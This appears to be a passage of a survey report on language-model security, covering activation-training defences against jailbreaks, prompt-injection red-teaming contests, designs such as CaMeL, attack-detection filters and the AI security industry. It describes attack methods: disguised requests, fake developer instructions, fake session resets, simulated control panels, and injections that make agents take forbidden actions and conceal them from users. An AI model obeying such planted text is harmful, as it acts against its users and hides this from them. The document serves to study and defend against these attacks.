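L = Σₗ Σₜ ‖h(disguised)[ℓ, t] − h₀(plain)[ℓ, t]‖²,

where h gives the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the original model. The first sum covers every layer ℓ. The second covers only the tokens t that both prompts share at the end, typically about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. At that point the model has read the whole request but hasn't begun to reason about it. About 100 such pairs were enough for each model, along with 100 harmless instructions to limit the damage to normal behaviour.

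For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained models to give the disguised request the same written output as the plain one. They then trained a separate attacker, a language model with seven billion weights, from scratch against each defended model. The table gives the share of about 100 harmful requests for which at least one of 40 attempts worked. The last column shows how activation training changed the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

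| Model | No defence | Output training | Activation training | MMLU, before and after activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% → 57.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% → 70.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% → 66.9% |

Models with activation training also remained resistant when the researchers replaced their reasoning with text in which the model had already decided to comply. These models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models with output training complied.

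The method did much worse against prompt injection. Given eight tries to make the model begin its reply with a chosen word, the attacker succeeded on 37% to 63% of examples for four of the models and on at least 96% for Gemma. This is possibly because the model has already learned to refuse the harmful request beneath a disguise, but may never have learned to ignore planted instructions.

These results against jailbreaks are promising, but the test was smaller than the one circuit breakers failed. The attacker trained on only 15 requests and made about 1,800 attempts in all, and no people took part. Shah and colleagues did not test attacks that use the model's gradients, and they warn that such attacks may succeed. Anyone who has the weights may not need an attack, since subtracting a single direction from Qwen3-8B's activations undid the defence and made the model comply with most jailbreaks.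 A drop of three to eight points on general knowledge is also a large loss for a developer whose customers compare models on such tests.

### Does a jailbreak make the model less capable?

A jailbreak might defeat every safeguard and still yield poor answers, because the model has to decode a cipher or keep up a role while it works. If so, attackers would pay for their success, and a developer could count that as some protection. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues measured this loss as

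(accuracy without a jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it.

According to Zhu and colleagues, that study tried eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using questions on mathematics and biology. The loss ranged from almost nothing for some attacks to more than 90% for PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request.

Zhu and colleagues tested newer models with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. They put harmless biology and science questions into each jailbreak, tried ten ways of asking, and kept the best score. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2%.

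The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and a weak model often fails because it can't decode the question. Better models can, so this part of the loss shrinks as models improve. PAIR and TAP may instead soften or change the question until the model answers it, and a more capable model will give a better answer to the wrong question. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that leave the question intact, so their results don't show that the loss from rewriting has shrunk.

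The loss was also larger on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. Anthropic's classifier team had seen larger losses on the same science questions with an older model, Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one jailbreak and to 32.3% under another.

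Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks reducing a model's performance when they argue that it is safe to release. That seems right for questions and answers, since an attacker can choose the jailbreak that reduces performance least. Longer tasks may be different. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, several jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average.

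## How easily can AI agents be hijacked by planted instructions?

Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, ten of which aimed to stop prompt injection. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent this kind of attack, because a planted instruction often asks for something ordinary, such as marking an email as read. The action is harmful only because the user didn't want it.

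### Data and instructions in one text

In 2023 Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues argued in *Not What You've Signed Up For* that an application which lets a language model read web pages or email blurs the line between data and instructions, so an attacker can steer the application without typing into it. They demonstrated this on Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. In one message, a colleague says the team lunch has moved to Friday and asks for the calendar to be updated. The application combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the messages into one long text, which the model continues. Every token in that text affects what the model is likely to write next, including whether it writes a command to change the calendar. The application can put markers around the messages to show where they came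 from, and developers train models to give such material less authority. These measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in the messages, but they don't guarantee that it will ignore them, because the markers are tokens too and the training only produces a tendency.

The colleague's sentence is harmless, but the assistant can't tell from its wording whether to act on it. A user who had asked the assistant to keep the calendar up to date would want the change, while one who asked only for a summary might not. The same is true of a stranger's request to forward a document. To decide correctly, the model has to work out who wrote each sentence and what the user wanted, using text that the attacker partly wrote.

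Programmers largely fixed the similar flaw in databases by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no second channel for that.

Many attacks imitate text that the agent treats as authoritative. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a 2025 contest in which one of the most common strategies was to write what looked like new instructions from the developer. Variants of this strategy worked on every model and for every target behaviour. Other participants made the agent act as if a new session had begun with different rules. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Kolter warned in late 2026 that attackers had moved on to long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

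### How the Arena collects attacks

Much of the public evidence on how often such attacks succeed comes from the Arena, a website that Gray Swan launched in September 2024. Participants choose a scenario and an agent, then write text intended to make the agent take one specified forbidden action. The agent's environment is simulated, so successful attacks don't move real money or leak real patients' records.

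Participants don't know which model they are attacking. In the contest published in 2026, the site gave each model a random name, different for each participant, and listed the models alphabetically by those names. The first model on the list was the default choice, so each model had about the same chance of being the default. If participants had known which model was which, they might have avoided the models with the best reputations or targeted them first.

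Cash prizes attract skilled people and influence what they do, so a contest's success rates depend partly on what it rewards. The 2025 contest paid out $171,800 for the total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Rewarding total successes encourages participants to reuse one working attack everywhere, while rewarding the first success encourages them to work on models that nobody has broken yet.

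An automatic judge decides within moments whether an attack has worked, so participants can revise their text and try again. In 2025 they could appeal its decisions to human experts from the British and American government AI institutes. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also worked on the later study. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that because real attackers adapt their methods to each target, security tests have to keep changing too, and that contests are a way to achieve this.

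### The 2025 competition

The contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and covered 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent was a clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the participant had to make it reveal another patient's records. In another, the agent sold insulin, and the participant had to get it to sell at least 1,250 vials at ten times the legal maximum price. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

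Participants could attack an agent by typing to it directly or by planting text in something it would read, such as a log file. The table gives the share of sessions in which they succeeded.

| Type of violation | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a forbidden goal | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
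| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones, and almost nine times as often when the goal was a prohibited action. One likely reason is that safety training had concentrated on what users ask for. But some of the gap may come from the tasks, because the contest used different scenarios for direct and indirect attacks, and one of the four categories has no indirect results.

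The contest's organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, agents broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most agents broke the rules in nearly all of them. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks. They also include attacks replayed on models those attacks had already beaten, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, were vulnerable too.

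### The 2026 study and the attacks users don't see

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a second contest, which covered only indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The main results exclude a trial round that used four of the scenarios.

Eighteen scenarios involved agents with tools for tasks such as shopping or managing a home, and fifteen involved coding agents. In the other eight, the agent operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The forbidden action always resembled the agent's real work, so the agent couldn't spot the planted instruction just by noticing that it was off topic. A coding agent with a bug to fix might receive an instruction to insert a secret way into the program.

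In nearly all the scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. Most people read only an agent's final answer, because the log of its actions is long and tedious. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and then a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply concealed the attack. The attack had to score above 7 on each criterion. The researchers chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

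Requiring the attack to stay hidden lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, took the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply satisfied the second judge in about 53% of those cases, for a success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5%. Its reply satisfied the second judge in about 24% of the cases where it took the forbidden action, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. When a reply failed to satisfy the second judge, an attentive user might have noticed something wrong, but the agent had already acted.

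Participants succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with tools, 3.1% on agents operating a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. The coding scenarios were based on records of real coding sessions, so similar material may have been in the models' training data. If so, the lower rate may be more realistic, and the artificial scenarios may overstate agents' vulnerability. Rates also varied widely between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it was operating a computer and 8.9% when it was using tools.

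Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful was fake reasoning, the kind of attack that OpenAI later credited to GPT-Red, but it worked only 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. Strategy is therefore a poor predictor of whether an attack works, and the exact wording seems to matter much more. One participant wrote all 63 of the nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, so that the planted text seemed to come from whoever ran the system.

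For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Participants evidently weren't running out of attacks that worked when the contest ended, though many of the later successes may have been earlier attacks adapted to other scenarios.

### Limits of the 2026 figures

The attackers knew more than a stranger sending an email would, but they had only one turn. An attacker who can plant several messages or respond to the agent's actions might do better.

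Participants could switch between models freely, and they made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro but about 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. Still, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not clearly have higher success rates. Uneven effort is therefore unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.5% versus 8.5%.

The organisers switched off written reasoning, or "thinking", for all but three models and asked developers to turn off the filters that normally protect some of the models. The results are therefore for models without those filters, often in a weaker mode than customers use. Evidence on how much thinking matters is limited. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on two versions of Kimi K2, the attacks succeeded 30% of the time on the version that thinks and 35% on the one that doesn't. The 2025 contest was inconclusive, as thinking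 helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the study's authors, and Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the contest. Participants couldn't see the models' names, which makes it hard for a company to influence which models they attack. But several of the companies also helped to design the scenarios, and could have favoured ones that their own models handle well. Any such advantage didn't help all of them, since the weaker group included Meta's SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, and the models from Amazon, which had also helped with the scenarios.

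### Did agents become safer between the two contests?

The 27.1% figure from 2025 and the 8.5% figure from 2026 measure different things, so they do not show that agents became three times safer.

| | 2025 contest | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Headline rate counts | Sessions | Single attempts |
| Length of attack | One or several turns | One turn |
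| Attack must stay hidden | No | Yes, in nearly all scenarios |
| Models | 22 | 13 |

A rate per session is normally higher than a rate per attempt. Counted per attempt, the rates were 3.4% in the 2025 contest and 3.2% in the 2026 contest, but comparing these rates is also a poor way to measure change. The 2025 figure mixes direct attacks with the more successful indirect ones, the 2026 figure excludes attacks that the user could have noticed, and the contests used different models and scenarios.

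Replaying the same attacks on an older and a newer model gives a fairer comparison. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for any combination of model and scenario. These worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is tilted against Gemini 2.5 Pro because some of the attacks, at most 369, were developed on it. But even if all of those worked, about 36% of the others would still have worked on it too. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore better at resisting known attacks. It wasn't in the live contest, so these results don't show how well it resists new attacks that people devise against it.

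### Transfer runs mainly one way

The replayed attacks also show how well an attack on one agent works on another. The gibberish suffixes of 2023 seemed to transfer between similar models. With planted instructions, transfer depends heavily on how robust the original target was.

The selection included 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of these worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus. Attacks in the 2025 contest had followed the same pattern, and models from the same developer had shared weaknesses.

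Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits something basic in how all these models follow instructions. This is plausible, but the choice of scenarios may also explain part of the result. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, presumably those where agents are easiest to hijack. Attacks written for these scenarios would do well on other models even if they weren't unusually strong. Comparing attacks within each scenario would help separate the two explanations.

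A developer who tests an agent with attacks collected from weak models will get a falsely reassuring result. An attacker can benefit from developing an attack on the most resistant model available and then using it on less resistant ones.

### Are more capable models harder to hijack?

Both contests compared models' resistance with their scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions used as a rough measure of ability. In the 2026 study, models with higher GPQA scores were slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation between score and attack success rate was only −0.31 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% of the time on Kimi.

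With only 13 models, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.55 in size to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. There is some sign of a link within single model families. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5, the smallest. The pattern was weaker in the 2025 contest, where GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

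Training explains the differences better than general ability does. A more capable model may be better at distinguishing text in an email from its user's instructions, but it is also better at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's. Developers therefore can't count on general improvements in models to fix the problem.

### The contests of late 2026

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a challenge called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the total for the previous indirect-injection contest. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. The rules require a person to operate each agent under test and bar anyone who ignores an agent that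 starts doing things it shouldn't.

Fredrikson told Kahn that the models on the public Arena now run with guardrails. That makes the tested systems more like real products. But success rates from this setting can't be compared with those from the 2026 study, where the filters were off, because a lower rate might only mean that the filters work.

Attack success rates could fall without any improvement in the models if skilled attackers become scarcer. In the first Arena contest, in 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the most resistant chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

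Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results, listed 19 Arena challenges by December 2026. The newest of these ran in the second half of November with 24 models. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The tracker has a separate benchmark for prompt injection, which measures how often at least one of 15 attacks gets through. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron, iAfrica reports. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the 15 attacks were independent, 2.3% would correspond to about 0.16% per attack and 94.3% to about 17%. Independence is a poor assumption here, as it was for the contests, but the gap is too large for that to matter. A company that builds an agent on one of the weaker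 models faces much more risk unless it adds its own protections.

### Training agents to ignore planted text

Training an agent to resist injection takes many examples of successful attacks, and automated tools can supply thousands. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which the larger collection of attacks gave the worse result. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm used two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods not used in training.

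In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 scenarios, and the other failed in 11. With so few scenarios, the difference could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried. Their explanation is that a tool which finds a working trick keeps rewording it, so training on thousands of its versions protects against that trick but not others.

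Their own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. The researchers tested PIPETTE on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in simulated accounts for email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues published AgentDojo in 2024, and it has become a standard test for agents. It measures how often planted instructions succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes, so a defence can't score well by making the agent useless.

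Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on agents trained with PIPETTE. Attackers that revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hardest scenarios. Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of ordinary tasks before training and 64.95% after, a difference of three tasks out of 97, so PIPETTE did no obvious damage. The filter PromptGuard blocked one attack slightly more often than PIPETTE did, but it discarded every document it flagged, and the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

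These are good results for training, but the models were small and no people attacked them. Attacks that succeed in even a few scenarios also give a persistent attacker a way in.

### Taking the choice of actions away from untrusted text

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better-trained models won't be enough and that developers also need to design the surrounding system so that untrusted text can't control what the agent does. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025. Their co-authors included Carlini and Tramèr, who had spent years breaking other researchers' defences.

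CaMeL divides the agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program. Suppose the user writes, "Send the plumber's invoice to my accountant, at the address in her last email."

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, finds the accountant's last email, extracts an address from it and sends the invoice to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line.
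3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, such as finding the address in the email, the interpreter passes the text to the second model. This model has no tools and can only return the requested piece of data.
4. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against written security rules. If a rule forbids the action, it stops or asks the user for approval.

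If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the second model may well treat it as a genuine command, but it can't delete anything, and the program has no step that deletes the inbox. The first model never reads the email, so the instruction can't change the plan.

Even when the plan is fixed, an attacker can tamper with the data it uses. A forged email might contain the attacker's address in place of the accountant's, and the program would then send the invoice to the attacker. The labels are meant to prevent this. They record that the address came from an email and that the invoice may go only to certain people, so the interpreter can refuse to send it or require confirmation first.

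This protection holds however the planted text is worded, provided that the interpreter works correctly and the rules are right, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. In that sense it is a guarantee, like the certificates for image classifiers, and like them it reduces performance. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and needed nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

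Some of the lost usefulness is unavoidable. A user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email wants outside text to determine the agent's actions. An agent that has to write its plan before it reads anything will also struggle when the next step depends on what it finds. This is especially hard for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, since they normally look at the screen before deciding where to click. In 2026, Foerster and colleagues proposed a version of the design for such agents.

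CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the accuracy of its reports to the user. In the hidden-deadline example, the agent would plan to read the inbox and report what is urgent, so a planted instruction couldn't make it mark a message as read. But if the second model reads all the messages together, the instruction could still make it leave the deadline out of the summary, and the user would miss the deadline.

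Someone also has to write the security rules, and organisations differ on who may see what. Strict rules trigger frequent requests for approval, and users who see many of them tend to click "yes" without reading.

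## How did the research become a security business?

A bank or hospital that wants to use an AI agent rarely has anyone on staff who could build a system like CaMeL or carry out an adaptive attack. It can pay a security company instead, and some of the researchers who developed the attacks have founded such companies. Fredrikson and Kolter run Gray Swan, and others have sold their companies to large technology firms.

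### The founding of Gray Swan

Gray Swan's founders most likely started the company in 2023 and launched it publicly in mid-2024, though published accounts disagree about when it began. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a translated Forbes profile, gives 2023 and traces the idea to that year's gibberish suffixes. *Gray Swan AI*, an entry in an online software directory, gives 2024, which probably refers to the public launch. Forbes reports that OpenAI became the first customer less than a month after the launch and used Gray Swan's technology to attack its o1 models. Those models came out in late 2024, which makes a 2023 launch unlikely. Gray Swan's *Latest News* also lists the public launch beside an item from July 2024.

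Andy Zou's role is harder to document, but he was probably a founder who is no longer listed. The directory names him as the third founder, but it also mixes up Gray Swan's two main products, and Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists only Fredrikson and Kolter as co-founders. However, Zou led the circuit-breaker work that Gray Swan published with Carnegie Mellon in 2024, and the company issued an update on its founding team at about that time.

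### From the papers to the products

In July 2024, Gray Swan released nanoGCG, a free, faster version of the greedy coordinate gradient attack. The attack needs the model's weights, so it is of limited use to a business that rents a closed model.

Gray Swan sells an attack program called Shade. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, describes it as an AI agent that attacks a customer's model before release and again whenever programmers change the software. According to *Investing in Gray Swan*, an account by the investor Wing Venture Capital, Shade is a language model that adapts its attacks to each system. Like the attack in the 2023 paper, Shade is meant to automate the search for jailbreaks, but its method sounds closer to PAIR, in which one language model writes prompts for another.

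Cygnal is a guardrail that checks prompts, replies and an agent's tool use against rules the customer writes, and blocks whatever breaks them. A bank might forbid its agent to email account details to outside addresses. Circuit breakers instead change the model's weights, which a customer of a closed model can't do.

Gray Swan trains both products on attacks from the Arena, its contest website. Human attackers are cheap by security industry standards. Forbes describes a security engineer at the games company Blizzard who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 per challenge.

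Gray Swan claimed 15,000 participants in May 2026 and more than 23,000 later that year. It also advertises over three million attack attempts, but most presumably failed. At the earlier contests' success rate of a little over 3%, three million attempts would include roughly 100,000 working attacks. Many of these are probably variations on the same few tricks, which makes them less useful for training, as the PIPETTE experiment suggested.

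Wing Venture Capital argues that this collection protects Gray Swan from competitors. But attacks lose value as newer models become resistant to them, so Gray Swan has to keep paying people to find new ones.

### Investors and customers

On 28 May 2026, Gray Swan announced that it had raised $40 million in a round led by the investment firms Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. Forbes reported a valuation of $200 million. If that includes the new money, the investors bought about a fifth of the company. In August, Carnegie Mellon University's *News Archives 2026* (2026) reported the company's move to a larger office in Pittsburgh.

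Gray Swan says it has more than 20 customers, including AI developers and other large businesses. Forbes reports that most of its revenue comes from the leading AI developers, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as clients. With so few large customers, Gray Swan could lose a substantial share of its revenue if one of them left.

Link also points out that 11 recent system cards cite Gray Swan. (A system card describes a model's risks and the tests its developer ran.) The citations are good evidence that developers use Gray Swan's attacks, but they don't show how well Cygnal protects a bank.

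Gray Swan's partnership with Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company, is the clearest sign of business outside the AI laboratories. Link says customers can use Gray Swan's protection directly within Snowflake's platform. According to Forbes, Snowflake also uses Gray Swan's software to test its own agents, for instance by looking for hidden instructions on websites that could make an agent email unpublished earnings to an attacker. A Snowflake researcher told Forbes that Gray Swan can protect against very subtle attacks, but Snowflake's investment arm took part in the funding round, so the researcher's endorsement isn't independent.

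### Other companies and their buyers

Several companies that tested or protected AI systems were acquired between 2024 and 2026. The information in the table comes from the buyers' announcements, except for the origins of Robust Intelligence and Promptfoo.

| Company | Origin | Buyer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Research at Harvard, 2019 | Cisco | Completed September 2024 |
| Invariant Labs | Spin-off from ETH Zurich | Snyk | Announced June 2025 |
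| Protect AI | No university named | Palo Alto Networks | Completed July 2025 |
| Lakera | Founders from Google and Meta, 2021 | Check Point | Agreed September 2025 |
| Promptfoo | Tool for software developers, 2024 | OpenAI | Agreed March 2026 |

Robust Intelligence grew out of Yaron Singer's research at Harvard, according to NVIDIA's *Robust Intelligence CEO Yaron Singer on the AI Podcast*, and sold an "AI firewall" that surrounds a customer's models. Cisco invested in the company and later bought it. One practical reason, according to Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024), is that Cisco already sells the equipment that carries its customers' network traffic and can build the firewall's checks into it.

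Snyk (2025) lists Florian Tramèr, who had helped create AgentDojo and CaMeL, among the leaders of Invariant Labs. The company spun off from ETH Zurich in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025), so Snyk bought it within about a year.

The other three companies had no documented university origin. Palo Alto Networks (2025) made Protect AI part of a product that scans models for weaknesses, attacks them and protects them in use. Former Google and Meta experts founded Lakera, according to Check Point (2025). Like Gray Swan, Lakera collects attacks from the public, using Gandalf, a game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, began with a general testing tool. They write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they soon found security tests were among the biggest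 obstacles to releasing AI products, especially at large companies.

Press estimates put the price of Lakera at $300 million (Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*) and the price of Protect AI at about $500 million (GeekWire, cited in Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems*, 2025). Neither buyer disclosed what it paid. AI companies were still a small part of the market. SecurityWeek counted 426 security deals in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight such deals the year before.

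### Free tools for attacking a model

Anyone can run many of the published attacks without hiring a security company. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, from NVIDIA and other institutions, modelled their scanner garak on Nmap, a program that finds the computers and services on a network by sending data and analysing the responses. As Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe it, a test goes as follows:

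1. The user connects garak to a model or chatbot.
2. Programs called probes send it up to thousands of prompts. Each probe looks for one weakness, such as a tendency to recommend software packages that don't exist. (An attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code.)
3. Optional "buffs" rephrase the prompts or put them into code.
4. Detectors look for signs of failure in the replies, using keywords or a classifier.
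5. Garak produces a report and a list of the prompts that worked.

One Garak probe contains ready-made suffixes from greedy coordinate gradient, and users with a suitable model can generate new ones. The detectors are the weak point because a keyword search finds only failures that someone anticipated. Fixed prompts also go out of date, so Garak includes an attacker model that writes new prompts in response to the target's replies.

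Microsoft's red team built PyRIT for its own work and had used it in more than 100 operations before Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues described it in *PyRIT* (2024). The toolkit includes PAIR, TAP and greedy coordinate gradient, and it can hold long conversations with the target and record them in full. In a demonstration with GPT-4o as the attacker, it obtained the passwords for the first four of Gandalf's ten levels. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) credits PyRIT with moving the team from fully manual attacks to a mix of manual and automated work, and acknowledges that it can also help attackers.

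With these tools available, a commercial service has to offer something more, such as unpublished attacks, experts who understand the results, or software that a customer's staff can use without training.

### How well do the filters work?

Check Point advertises that Lakera's product detects more than 98% of attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of harmless inputs. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), published four months before Check Point's announcement, reported much worse results for Lakera Guard. The paper tested each filter with the prompt alone and then with the application's standing instructions in front of it.

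| Filter | Attacks caught, prompt alone | False alarms, prompt alone | Attacks caught, with instructions | False alarms, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 5.7% | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Protect AI's LLM Guard | 60.4% | 12.3% | 56.2% | 36.3% |
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 6.6% | 48.0% | 7.4% |

Lakera Guard had the best overall accuracy of the three, 74.6%, when the instructions were included. With the prompt alone, LLM Guard scored 67% and Lakera Guard 60.8%. The test doesn't disprove Check Point's figures, because Lakera may have improved its filter in the meantime and measured it on other prompts. But a buyer can't know which set of prompts is more like the attacks it will face.

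The false-alarm rate matters so much because attacks are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are attacks. A filter with Check Point's figures would catch 98 of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in six would be correct. With the outside test's figures for the prompt alone, it would catch 50 attacks and raise about 5,700 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

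Agents make the problem worse, because an agent may read several documents during a task and one false alarm can stop the task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran detectors on the harmless material that agents receive from their tools in AgentDojo. The second version of Protect AI's detector flagged 30.1% of this material and would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. It had flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so testing it on those would not have revealed the problem. Other detectors did far better, and one from Horizon Labs flagged nothing.

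A detector can achieve a low false-alarm rate by blocking very little. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven detectors on legal contracts with and without hidden instructions. Some flagged nearly every contract, and the PromptGuard models flagged almost none. A detector's score for a contract with a hidden instruction depended heavily on its score for the same contract without one. No detector beat a simple search for suspicious phrases in every respect, and the researchers judged none usable for this purpose. Even the highest-scoring detector, from Horizon Labs, seemed to detect that someone had edited a contract but not whether the edit was hostile.

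PIGuard was the hardest filter to get past among those Nasr and colleagues attacked, but *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that it would have stopped 59.8% of harmless tasks.

Results for a single product can also vary widely. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) found that LLM Guard caught every attack but raised the most false alarms of the three products tested. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) included a test in which the harmless prompts contained language that looked like an attack. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of these prompts, LLM Guard caught no attacks, and at a 5% limit it caught 0.3%. A buyer can't learn much from either result without knowing what its own harmless messages look like.

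Buyers can measure false alarms by running the filter on their own past messages before paying for it. Missed attacks are much harder to count because nobody notices most of them, especially if the attacker also plants instructions for the agent to hide what it did.

Gray Swan advertises that Cygnal has the highest block rate, the fewest false alarms and the shortest delay on the market. This claim is convincing only if outsiders can repeat the comparison. Gray Swan has a good reason not to publish all its attacks, since criminals could use them. But a customer that tests Cygnal with Shade would learn little about how well it stops other attackers, because Gray Swan trains both products on attacks from the Arena. A fairer test would be to hire attackers with no connection to Gray Swan, tell them how Cygnal works and let them adapt to it.

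### Kolter's two roles

Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and chairs its Safety and Security Committee. According to Wing Venture Capital, the committee has four members and can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. He is also co-founder and chief scientist of a company that sells to OpenAI.

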